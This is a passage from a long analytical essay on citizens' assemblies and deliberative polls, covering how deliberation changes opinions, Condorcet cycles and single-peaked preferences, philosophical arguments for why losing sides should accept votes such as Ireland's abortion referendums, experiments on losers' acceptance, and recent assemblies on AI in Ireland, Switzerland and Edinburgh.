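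Catholics and Protestants in Omagh held similar views on the schools before they met, so their discussions could not test whether deliberation helps communities settle a dispute between them. *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* (Pow and Garry, 2023) compares discussions of a subject that divides the two communities with discussions of one that doesn't. In autumn 2018, 75 people in Northern Ireland spent two weekends discussing social care for older people. The following March, 49 people spent a day comparing possible forms of a united Ireland with staying in the United Kingdom. In both groups, more than 90% said that they could speak freely and that the discussion was respectful. But 63% of the social care group said their views had changed, while 55% of the united Ireland group said theirs had not.

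This fits the idea that people hold more tightly to opinions that are part of their identity, as many opinions about abortion or assisted dying are, especially among religious people. But the social care group also met for much longer, which might explain the difference, and people are not very good at judging how much they have changed their own minds.

Evidence on moral questions is more limited. In Colorado, like-minded groups moved further apart from each other on civil unions. Members of Ireland's Assembly became more liberal on abortion, but there was no comparison group, so the cause can't be established. In France, most of the undecided members seem to have ended up opposing assisted dying, so the group became more certain but no closer to agreement.

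### Why people move

Deliberation might change opinions because people learn new facts, hear from those a decision would affect, have to give reasons, or have a facilitator who keeps the discussion fair. An assembly provides all of these at once, so researchers have to separate them to find out which matter.

To test whether new facts alone change opinions, researchers can give some people the briefing papers without the discussion. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier studies of this kind, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Facts may still matter, because people also learn them from the discussion. In Omagh, the share of participants who knew that schools get more money for older pupils rose from 22% to 79%.

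Larry Diamond, one of the researchers on America in One Room, told Stanford News (2021) that "people began to see one another as human beings", and the article attributes the shift in attitudes to learning how a policy would affect others. On immigration, for example, many participants talked about their undocumented relatives or acquaintances, though the sample included no undocumented immigrants because only registered voters could take part. These accounts may well have changed people's opinions, but nobody tested this. Organisers assigned participants to small groups at random, so by chance some groups would have included more people with such relatives or acquaintances. If hearing from them matters, opinions should have shifted more in those groups.

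*How Can You Think That?* (2013), a working paper on Omagh, tested whether people change their minds because they learn the arguments. After the event, 124 participants and a control group of 150 listed reasons people might give for and against four proposals. The participants listed over 35% more reasons than the controls, and they learned more in groups with a wider range of opinions. Learning did not depend on religion, and Protestants picked up at least as many arguments for mixed classes as Catholics did. A month later, participants still listed more arguments than the controls, but the gap had shrunk.

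Attitudes changed significantly on only one of the four proposals, and learning the arguments did not explain that change. People may have been persuaded by something else, such as who was speaking, or the number of arguments may be a poor measure of how convincing they were. People can also understand an opponent's case much better and still reject it, and that understanding is worthwhile in itself if both sides have to live under the same law.

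The role of facilitators is largely untested in these studies. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, which is reassuring about bias. But only a comparison with unmoderated groups could show whether moderators helped, and the same goes for the software that now does some of their work. Comparing the Colorado and Dallas groups does not isolate the effect of facilitation either, because they differed in their mix of opinions, their briefing materials and how they reached conclusions.

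### Majorities that go round in circles

Voting may give a confusing result even when the voters have thought carefully about the question. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a majority cycle.

Suppose an assembly of 99 members must choose between a full ban on abortion, abortion on limited grounds such as rape, and abortion on request. The members fall into three equal groups.

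| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Full ban | Limited grounds | On request |
| 33 | Limited grounds | On request | Full ban |
| 33 | On request | Full ban | Limited grounds |

A thoughtful person could hold the view in the last row, though it may look odd. She might believe that women should decide for themselves, but that if the law does protect the foetus, it must protect every foetus equally. A law allowing abortion only on limited grounds would seem to her the worst option, because it makes a foetus's protection depend on how it was conceived and makes women prove they were raped.

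A full ban beats limited grounds by 66 to 33, because the first and last groups prefer it. Limited grounds beats abortion on request by the same margin, with the support of the first and second groups. But abortion on request also beats a full ban by 66 to 33, with the support of the second and last groups. Whichever option the assembly adopts, there is another that two-thirds of its members prefer.

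If the chair holds a ballot between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result.

| First ballot | Winner | Then votes against | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban or limited grounds | Full ban | On request | On request |
| Limited grounds or on request | Limited grounds | Full ban | Full ban |
| Full ban or on request | On request | Limited grounds | Limited grounds |

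The option that enters the voting last always wins. A chair who knew the members' preferences could therefore decide which law passes by setting the order of the options, even if every ballot were fair and every majority large.

Members who see this coming also have a reason to vote against their real preferences. In the first order, supporters of a full ban win the first ballot but end up with abortion on request, the result they like least. If 17 of them voted for limited grounds instead, it would win the first ballot by 50 to 49 and then beat abortion on request. Ireland's Assembly also decided through successive ballots, but nobody asked members to rank all the options, so we cannot know whether another order would have changed the outcome.

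### Preferences that line up

A cycle cannot happen if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the three abortion laws are ordered from strict to permissive, with limited grounds in the middle, the first two groups of members fit this pattern. The last group does not, because its members like the middle option least.

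Now suppose that after discussion the members of the last group still want abortion on request but would accept limited grounds as their second choice. Limited grounds now beats both a full ban and abortion on request by 66 to 33, so it wins whatever order the votes are taken in. Each option is still the first choice of the same 33 members. The only change is that all the members now see the question as one about how permissive the law should be.

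The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds in general. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the option favoured by the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, beats every alternative. Voters also gain nothing by misrepresenting their preferences. That option is easy to defend as a compromise, which matters if an assembly has to explain its recommendation to the public.

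List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked. In nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, participants ranked three to five options per issue before and after talking. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and calculated the share that fitted. In the example above, the share is 66 out of 99, which is the lowest possible with three options and no ties, because any line fits four of the six possible rankings.

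On average, the share rose by ten percentage points. But the rise depended heavily on how much people had already discussed the issue.

| Kind of issue | Examples | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention (7 issues) | Texas electricity policy; sharing tax revenue between towns | +14 points |
| Moderate attention (3 issues) | General goals for electricity supply | +12 points |
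| Prominent (3 issues) | Australia's head of state; the British monarchy; a local airport | −1 point |

The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on tax sharing in New Haven, Connecticut. Those options had an obvious order, from letting each town keep its own taxes to forcing towns to share.

Participants became more alike in how they ordered the options, but they still disagreed about which was best. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

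To check whether people had simply copied rankings from politicians they trusted, List and colleagues compared participants who did well on a factual quiz at the end with those who did badly. The share rose by 15 points among the better informed and by five among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise. On the three prominent issues, it rose by eight points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the others. For people who learn little, a weekend of discussing a familiar subject may muddle views that were quite orderly before.

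Abortion was an extremely prominent issue in Ireland, so these figures suggest that the Assembly's discussions would not have done much to line up its members' preferences. But the main options have a natural order, so those preferences may have been close to lining up already. None of the 13 issues was a moral question like abortion, so either guess could be wrong. It is also not always good for preferences to line up. The woman who preferred a full ban to allowing abortion on limited grounds had a moral reason for her ranking, and a facilitator who talked her out of it to get a tidier vote would be suppressing a real disagreement.

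Majority cycles may also be rare. In all 13 cases, one option beat or tied with every other, both before and after deliberation. Leaving options off the ballot may cause more trouble. Before the Australian deliberative poll in 1999, 170 participants most wanted a president elected by the people, 69 wanted one appointed by parliament, and 91 wanted to keep the Queen. Afterwards, 67 most wanted an elected president, 209 an appointed one, and 51 the Queen. People the organisers had interviewed who did not attend still favoured a directly elected president. That year's referendum offered only a choice between keeping the Queen and having a president appointed by parliament, and voters kept the Queen.

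### Who does well in a discussion

In 1997 the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favours people who speak calmly and argue in an approved style, who tend to have more education and status. Religious people may face a further disadvantage. Someone who opposes abortion because she believes God forbids it can persuade only people who share her faith with that reason. In a mixed group she must either find a secular argument that matters less to her or say little. If so, assemblies would drift towards secular conclusions even when nobody had refuted the religious ones.

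Some of the evidence supports Sanders. In Omagh, people with more education learned more arguments during the day, although this difference had disappeared a month later. The liberal shift among Ireland's Assembly members is what we would expect if Sanders were right, but we would also expect it if the liberal arguments were better.

Other results count against a general drift. In Dallas, Republicans moved towards Democrats on immigration, but Democrats became less supportive of several of their own party's economic ideas. Their support for a national minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 82% to 59%. Luskin and several colleagues later pooled 21 deliberative polls, covering about 2,600 pairings of a small group with an issue. They found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to move towards the views of their more advantaged members. This is the strongest evidence against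 Sanders's argument, at least for events with balanced materials and trained moderators, though again the researchers had helped to create the method.

These studies provide much less evidence about religion. The Omagh study compared Catholics with Protestants, not churchgoers with people who have no faith. Opposition grew during the French convention, which suggests that deliberation does not inevitably move people towards secular views. But a member who keeps quiet about her faith may still report in a survey that the discussion was respectful. Organisers could test directly whether being outnumbered makes religious members give way by asking members beforehand how religious they are and seating them at random. If it does, those who were the only religious member at their table should move further towards the majority view than those who sat with others of their faith.

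## Why should those who lose accept the result?

A third of Irish voters voted to keep the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, and most of them must have thought abortion just as wrong the day after the count. Philosophers have given several reasons why they should still accept the result. Some appeal to everyone's equal say in the vote, some to the good judgement of large groups, and some to what the public would think if it were better informed. Researchers have also tested whether losers accept such results in practice.

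### An equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the phrase "the circumstances of politics" for situations in which people need a common rule but disagree about what it should be. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that majority voting respects people in these situations because it gives each person's view the same weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend to agree. Those who lose learn only that more people took the other side, and they can go on thinking it is wrong.

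Majority rule treats everyone equally, as a coin toss would, but it also takes account of what they think. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, it is the only method that always gives a result (counting a tie as one), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Requiring 60% for any change would not treat the options alike, because it would favour whichever was already law.

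Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that equal treatment should take the form of equal votes. People's views of the common good depend partly on their own position, and they are often biased towards their own interests without noticing. If a few people decided for everyone, even with good intentions, the rest would have reason to doubt that their interests counted equally. With equal votes, everybody can see that they do. Anyone who then defies the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's.

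Christiano thinks the same reasoning limits what majorities can legitimately do. If a majority took away some people's votes or basic liberties, it would destroy the equality that gave its decisions authority. He also thinks a group that loses again and again has a weaker duty to accept the result.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to what they have at stake. In Ireland's marriage referendum, a woman who had waited years to marry her partner had the same single vote as a man whose life the result wouldn't change. But people often can't agree on who has the most at stake without first agreeing on the moral question. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child will think the foetus has the most to lose, while someone who doesn't will think the pregnant woman does. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids settling this in advance,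 but it counts a mild preference the same as a vital interest, and the woman waiting to marry could reasonably complain about that.

### Whether many minds judge better

Other philosophers think democratic decisions deserve acceptance because they tend to be good ones. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that a large, varied group often solves problems better than a small group of very able people, because able people tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which jurors who aren't experts each know something the others don't. One who grew up around knife fights notices that the stab wound is at the wrong angle, and an old man notices the marks of glasses on a witness's nose. Landemore has also argued for choosing representatives by lot, since a lottery preserves this variety.

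The jurors, though, agree that they are trying to find out whether the defendant did it. The mathematical model that Landemore draws on, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, likewise assumes that everyone would recognise a better solution when somebody found one. People who disagree about abortion don't share a standard like that, so a change that one member thinks improves the law can be the reason another opposes it.

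Landemore replies that her argument need only assume that some political answers are better than others by a standard independent of the vote, which could be relative to a community's own values. This helps with the parts of a moral dispute where people share a standard. When members at one table in Ireland's Assembly noticed that the draft ballot mentioned the rights of the unborn but not those of the woman, people on either side could see that something was missing. A variety of perspectives helps much less with the question of how much a foetus matters.

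In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that democracy has to make fairly good decisions, but argues that losers don't have to believe the majority is right. Knowing better than other people, he argues, doesn't give anyone authority over them. He compares a democratic decision to a jury's verdict, which people should treat as binding even if they privately think the jury got it wrong. A trial has this authority because it is fair and also tends to reach the right answer. A coin toss would be just as fair, but it wouldn't justify jailing anyone. On this view, a law binds those who voted against it if the method that produced it makes better decisions than chance would, and no other method that all reasonable people could accept does better. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

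Estlund's evidence that democracy does better than chance is that it can avoid disasters nearly everybody fears, such as famine and genocide. On abortion, people disagree about which outcome would be the disaster. Someone who thinks the majority has just legalised killing has little reason to be reassured by democracy's record on famines. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't solve this problem. It shows that large majorities are very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is a little better than chance, but nobody can show that voters are better than chance on questions like abortion.

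### What an informed public would think

Fishkin's argument for deliberative polls gives the losing side a different reason to accept the result. In *When the People Speak* (2009), he claims that a well-run poll shows what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the question. If he is right, a voter who disagrees with an assembly would have to consider seriously that she might have changed her mind if she had taken part.

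This works only if the assembly resembles the country, and chance alone can prevent that. Suppose that after careful thought 52% of a nation would support a reform and 48% would oppose it. If organisers draw 99 people at random, they will seat 51.5 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of about five. Opponents will have a majority if 49 or fewer supporters are drawn, which happens about 35% of the time. If the nation is split 60 to 40, opponents will have a majority only about 2% of the time.

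The table shows how often a purely random group would have a majority on the opposite side from the nation.

| Split in the nation | 23 people (Jersey's jury) | 99 people (Ireland's Assembly) | 526 people (America in One Room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 42% | 35% | 17% |
| 55 to 45 | 31% | 16% | 1% |
| 60 to 40 | 16% | 2% | almost never |

Random selection was unlikely to change the outcome on Ireland's main abortion question in 2018, because the public was split about two to one. It could easily have done so in 2002, when voters rejected a change to the abortion clause by 50.4% to 49.6%. A random group of 99 of those voters would have backed the change about 47% of the time. Chance could also have decided some of the Assembly's own ballots. Its members voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend the clause instead of deleting it. If the country had been evenly divided on this, a random group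 of 89 would still have split at least that widely, in one direction or the other, about 29% of the time.

Quotas for age, sex and region reduce the error a little if those traits correlate with people's opinions. But the members talk to one another, so their final votes aren't 99 independent samples of what the public would think. Holding two or more assemblies on the same question, with different members, would show how much the result depends on who takes part.

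Even a huge assembly would not fix the problem that most people refuse to come. *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports that only 3% of those invited to the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit held in 2011, agreed to attend, and only 70% of the people selected turned up. It also gives acceptance rates of 7% for British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform and 8% for a similar Dutch forum.

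Low acceptance does no harm if the people who accept are like those who refuse, but small differences between them matter a great deal. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people in a nation split 52 to 48 in favour of a proposal. If 5% of opponents accept but only 4% of supporters do, the pool will contain 240 opponents and 208 supporters. Supporters will then make up only 46% of the pool, so opponents will be the majority before the lottery takes place. Inviting 100,000 people would give the same 46%. A quota for prior opinion, which Ireland's recruiters did not set on abortion, can correct this if organisers have a good national survey to base it on.

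Fishkin's claim also depends on what the members hear. The Pro Life Campaign complained that Ireland's Assembly had not heard from parents who believed the abortion ban had saved their child's life. If their testimony would have changed votes, the Assembly showed only what the public would think after hearing some of the relevant people. The losing side would have much less to complain about if experts on its side had approved the briefing papers beforehand, as happens in Fishkin's polls.

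### Why defer to strangers?

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that even if an assembly were perfectly representative and fairly briefed, other citizens would have no reason to do what it recommends. Doing so would require blind deference, she argues, because citizens who were not there have not heard the arguments, cannot question the members, and cannot vote them out.

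Supporters of assemblies often answer that members are people like the rest of us. Lafont points out that members also disagree with one another, as the rest of us do. A voter who opposes abortion shares her starting point with some members who changed their minds and others who didn't, so she cannot tell whether she would have changed hers. An assembly may also resemble the public when it begins, but by the end its members know things that the public doesn't, so it no longer does. If politicians then follow its advice, most citizens must live under a law for which nobody has given them a convincing reason.

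According to the summary by Jacquet and Van der Does (2020) in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, Lafont also fears that assemblies could bypass public debate and create a new elite detached from the mass of citizens. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* makes the related criticism that legitimacy depends on citizens actively demanding justification from those in power, and that assemblies can undermine this because they are so useful to the authorities.

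Holding a referendum after the assembly answers much of this objection. Politicians can't simply impose the recommendation, and anyone who distrusts it can vote no. Campaigners have to persuade the whole country, so the public debate Lafont wants to protect takes place. Some voters may still follow the assembly without studying its reasons, but they have chosen to do so, much as people take a well-informed friend's advice.

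A referendum lets voters reject a proposal but not write it. In 2018, Irish voters who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape had no such option on the ballot. Lafont's worry therefore still applies to how an assembly and politicians decide what voters are asked.

Many people seem to share her view. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2025) reports the same experiment run in the United States, Ireland and Finland, which asked people to compare assemblies with different features. People found assemblies moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. Their reluctance is consistent with wanting assemblies to advise and somebody else to decide.

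### Voting on other people's rights

A referendum can give the majority power over a minority's most important interests. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that rights are useful because they protect a person when the majority would prefer otherwise. If so, a right that depends on the majority's permission fails to provide that protection. Studies of Australia's postal survey on same-sex marriage suggest that a vote can be painful for the minority even when it wins.

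Barbara Gamble (1997) found that between 1959 and 1993, American voters approved more than three-quarters of ballot measures that restricted minorities' civil rights, but only about a third of ballot measures in general. Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in 1998 that such measures did better in small communities than in large ones. Gamble's figures also reflect which measures campaigners chose to put forward, so we can't infer from them how voters would decide if a government held a referendum on extending a minority's rights.

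Waldron answers the general objection by asking who would decide instead. Judges also disagree about rights, and they too decide by majority vote, with fewer voters. He also thinks people too readily assume that the losing side in a vote on rights is the group whose rights are at stake. In the 2015 marriage referendum, gay people were the minority whose rights were at stake, but they won with the help of many heterosexual voters. The danger is greatest when a group with an interest in restricting a minority's rights outvotes that minority.

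Assemblies protect small groups less than they might appear to. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random draw of 99 people will seat about two of its members on average and none about 13% of the time. Organisers can guarantee places, but two people can't outvote the other 97. The two can still explain to the others how the law affects them, which is an advantage over a billboard campaign.

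The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has tried to limit what governments may put to a vote and how. Under its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, which dates from 2007 and was revised in 2022, a proposal must not violate international law or the Council's principles of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The question must be clear and must not suggest an answer, and voters must know what effect the result will have. Each question should deal with one connected subject, so that nobody has to accept one change to get another. Public authorities should provide balanced information and must not spend public money on campaigning.

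Countries that held fairly successful votes have not always met these standards. Australia's question was clear, but voters could not see which exemptions the law would contain. The Commission prefers votes on a general principle to be advisory, as Australia's vote and Slovenia's first vote on assisted dying were. Slovenia's second vote fit the code less well, because the No side needed votes from a fifth of the electorate to win. The Commission advises against requiring the winning side to reach a fixed share of the electorate. It also advises against requiring a minimum turnout, because that lets people defeat a proposal by staying at home. Ireland has been stricter than most countries about public money. In 1995 its Supreme Court ruled that the government could not use public funds to campaign for one side in a referendum.

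The ban on proposals that violate human rights does not fully answer Dworkin, because it helps least where people disagree about what the rights are. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights did not oblige countries to let same-sex couples marry. That year it also held that the convention's right to respect for private life does not include a right to abortion, although it found that Ireland had failed to give one woman a way to establish whether she qualified for a lawful one. The code therefore allowed Ireland to hold referendums on both questions, and allowed voters to decide either way.

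### Ireland in 1983 and 2018

In 1983 about two-thirds of Irish voters put the protection of the unborn into the constitution, and in 2018 about the same share took it out. Any account of why losers should accept a result has to apply to the losing side in both votes.

A vote is better understood as settling what a country will do than what is right. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* that an outvoted citizen learns he was mistaken about what the community as a whole really wills. If that applied to the morality of abortion, those who voted against the amendment in 1983 would have been mistaken for 35 years and then become correct. They had reason to obey the new clause and every right to campaign against it. When the Save the 8th campaign lost in 2018, it likewise conceded defeat the next day, but said that a majority could not turn a wrong into a right and promised to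 oppose the law that would follow.

The results are harder to explain for anyone who thinks large groups judge well, because two similar majorities reached opposite conclusions. One could argue that voters knew more in 2018. They had seen the state try to stop a pregnant 14-year-old rape victim from travelling for an abortion, which few people had in mind in 1983, and some had heard about the Assembly's hearings. This gives some reason to trust the later vote on how the clause worked in practice. But opponents of abortion can say that the voters of 1983 saw the moral status of the foetus more clearly and that their children lost sight of it. The two results cannot show which is true, so people may be tempted to conclude that the better procedure was the one that produced the answer they agree with.

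The equal-say argument holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the majority being right. But it is weaker when a decision lasts as long as the first one did. The youngest people who voted in 1983 were 52 by the 2018 referendum, so hardly any woman who could become pregnant in 2018 had ever had a vote on whether to keep the clause. Parliament could not remove it either. People who were children or not yet born when a vote was held had no say in it, so the argument gives them less reason to accept the result.

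Losers in Ireland could at least try to reverse the result in a later referendum. Doyle and Walsh count 32 amendments to the constitution by 2020, 14 of which concerned social and moral values. Losers have a stronger reason to accept a result if they have a realistic chance of overturning it, and a country could strengthen that reason by fixing a date for reconsidering the question. But a later vote can't undo what women suffered under the clause while it was in force, and an opponent of abortion would say the same about every abortion since 2019.

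### Whether losers accept it in practice

Until recently, researchers knew much more about assembly members than about everyone else. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of how assemblies and similar bodies affect the wider public and, in the long run, their own members. It found the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

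Later experiments focus on people who don't get their way, since winners tend to call almost any process fair. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read an invented story in which the country decided against their view. The researchers randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum made the decision, and whether a citizens' assembly had first recommended it, recommended the opposite, or not met. Respondents rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. Their average ratings, from 0 to 10, are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

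| How the country decided against the respondent | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling the assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following the assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum alone | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, overruling the assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum, following the assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

When parliament followed the assembly, respondents had lost in both bodies, but they still thought the process fairer than when parliament acted alone. A referendum raised fairness ratings more than an assembly did. Ratings were highest when both were held, though adding an assembly to a referendum helped only a little. The assembly affected ratings only among people who had little trust in politicians. Pilet et al. (2023) found a similar pattern in a survey of fifteen Western European countries, where supporters of opposition parties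 and people poorly represented by parliament favoured such assemblies more.

People with strong views on basic income responded much like people with weak ones. But people who feel strongly about a welfare payment may react differently from people who think their country has legalised killing. Only about 40% of respondents could correctly recall both the process and the outcome, though the results were similar for that group.

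In the Irish experiment, ignoring an assembly did not make matters worse than never holding one, but in a Belgian experiment it did. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) gave 3,102 people in Flanders invented newspaper articles about the regional government's spending on transport. In some versions, the government had asked 50 randomly chosen citizens for advice. Compared with an ordinary government decision, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale if the government followed the advice, and 0.64 points less fair if it ignored it. Their willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.45 points when the government followed the advice and fell by 0.53 when it did not.

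In Belgium, the government ignored advice it had requested itself, which may have seemed more insulting than a parliament disagreeing. Adopting only one of the two recommendations also left ratings slightly lower than having no assembly. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 real cases, in which about half the assemblies had some of their recommendations carried out and only four in ten had all of them carried out. Governments that adopt only the recommendations they like could therefore lose some public support.

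Losers also care whether an assembly's members resemble the population. *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports another Irish experiment on basic income, with 1,308 people, in which parliament always decided against the respondent and any assembly agreed with parliament. An assembly that closely matched the population raised both respondents' ratings of the process's fairness and their acceptance of the decision by about 60% of a standard deviation. The gain in fairness was about half as large if the assembly had five percentage points too many graduates, or too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent. With 20 points too many people who had initially disagreed, the gain disappeared.

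Ireland's Assembly on abortion had too many middle-class and highly educated members, but the Irish media hardly discussed this, so some of the public's confidence in the Assembly may have depended on not knowing it. That confidence would count as perceived legitimacy, but it is a poor reason to think the Assembly deserved it. Random selection may also matter less to the public than its advocates hope. Jacobs and Kaufmann's *The right kind of participation?* found that people thought a process more legitimate if it included a randomly selected group than if citizens had no part in it, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone. Where assemblies are less familiar, people may not trust them. When Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, surveyed voters in three American states that had used citizens' panels to review ballot measures, the average respondent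 was unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrusting them.

Assembly members seem to accept losing more readily than outsiders do. André Blais and three other political scientists studied an assembly of about 100 people that met in June 2023, and the National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* reports that the losing members accepted the result. Lafont would not be surprised, since these members had heard the reasons and had a chance to answer them.

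Few experiments have used a moral question. Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä (2019), in *A Matter of Life or Death*, surveyed 1,243 people in Finland in December 2017, while parliament was considering a real petition to legalise euthanasia. Respondents read that a group of politicians, experts or ordinary citizens had discussed euthanasia and recommended for or against allowing it. The story did not say how the citizens were chosen. Whether people agreed with the recommendation affected their ratings far more than who had made it. Expert groups were rated higher than groups of politicians on two of the four measures, and citizen groups did so on only one. Giving people who disagreed with the recommendation an argument for it made them approve of the process slightly less. The arguments were short and familiar, so a reply to people's actual concerns might have worked better.

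Most of the losers in this study supported euthanasia. About 71% of respondents were in favour and 10% against, and the researchers assigned the recommendations at random. As a result, roughly 430 supporters read that the group had advised against euthanasia, while about 60 opponents read that it had advised in favour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who believe that the law is about to permit a grave wrong.

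## What have assemblies on AI been asked so far?

Assemblies on AI have mostly discussed jobs, education, data and public spending. None has had to choose between two sides that each think the other is doing something gravely wrong. Ireland, which has more experience of such choices than most countries, has not held an assembly on AI.

### Ireland's missing assembly

In December 2025 a committee of the Irish parliament called for a Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology. The committee had been hearing evidence since June, and the assembly was one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report. According to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*, the others included a national register of AI risks and a rule requiring online platforms to turn off their recommendation systems by default.

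The committee repeated the call in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. Its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In the Fine Gael press release *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that AI would transform every sector, including education, healthcare and public services, and that the assembly should consider how the country should respond. He argued that earlier assemblies had created momentum for action. He also cited an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, and a report that teenagers as young as 13 were worried about their job prospects and online safety.

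That is a very wide subject, and it presupposes the transformation. Members could easily recommend training schemes and safeguards, but they would have to interpret the question loosely to say that some kinds of AI should not exist. The government could still narrow the question if it convened the assembly.

By early November 2026 it had not done so. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, now on the technology's trade-offs, in The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). The government had instead established an AI Office in July to coordinate the enforcement of European Union rules. Its seven board members include current and former civil servants, academics and company executives, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). In October the prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned a cabinet committee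 on AI that he would chair (The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026)). He also announced a forum on AI and work, which he said would include trade unions and other interested groups (LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026)).

These bodies can advise on jobs and enforce the rules, but none of them would show what ordinary people conclude after studying the subject. The committee also has little power to insist on an assembly, because ministers can leave its recommendation unanswered. In 2016, by contrast, Katherine Zappone could make action on abortion a condition of joining a government that needed her vote.

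### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss federal university of technology, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that organisers sent a questionnaire about AI and an invitation to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, about 2.5% of those invited. This is close to the 3% who accepted for Belgium's G1000.

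The organisers drew 40 members from the 177 volunteers. They adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group close to targets for age, sex, education and political position, and replaced dropouts the same way. This helped with education, as graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the members. It worked less well for geography, as the small canton of Jura had eight members while Geneva, with about seven times as many people, had six.

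The organisers did not list opinions about AI among their targets, although the questionnaire asked about them. Of the 734 respondents, 37% felt positive about AI and 31% felt negative. Organisers rarely have such information before a lottery. It would have let them check whether the people most worried about AI were more or less likely to volunteer.

Nobody gave the members a specific question. They spent the first day learning about AI, and on the second they heard more from experts and voted on which issues mattered most. This left eight groups of issues, which they reduced to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals and voted where they had to choose between them. The report gives no vote counts, so readers can't tell how close the votes were. In an exit survey, 39 members gave the final report an average of 10.4 out of 11, and none rated it negatively.

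Members made 20 proposals by the report's count, some addressed to politicians and others to society. They wanted a new federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help for people who have to change careers. They proposed a label certifying that a work was made by a person, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use or modify their work. They also asked for an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting each other.

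**The organisers' interests.** A professor from the AI centre gave the introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members then recommended lasting funds for research, naming EPFL among the institutions that should benefit. On average, they finished with a more favourable view of AI, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Their view of AI may have improved because they learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire. But the report doesn't mention any speaker who wanted to stop or sharply restrict AI, and a critic could reasonably ask whether hearing one would have changed the members' conclusions.

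In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the proposals addresses this concern directly. It appears only in the preamble, where members call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself.

No government commissioned this assembly, so none had promised to respond. The AI centre offers the results as "a working basis" for academic and political debate and plans to publicise them. Swiss campaigners could try to turn a proposal into a constitutional amendment by collecting signatures, but the assembly itself has no formal way to call a vote.

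### Edinburgh and Belgium

The University of Edinburgh's event in spring 2026 was a different kind of body, which its organisers called a "stakeholder assembly". It brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public for one day. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* doesn't describe them as chosen by lot, so their views can't be taken to represent those of the Scottish public.

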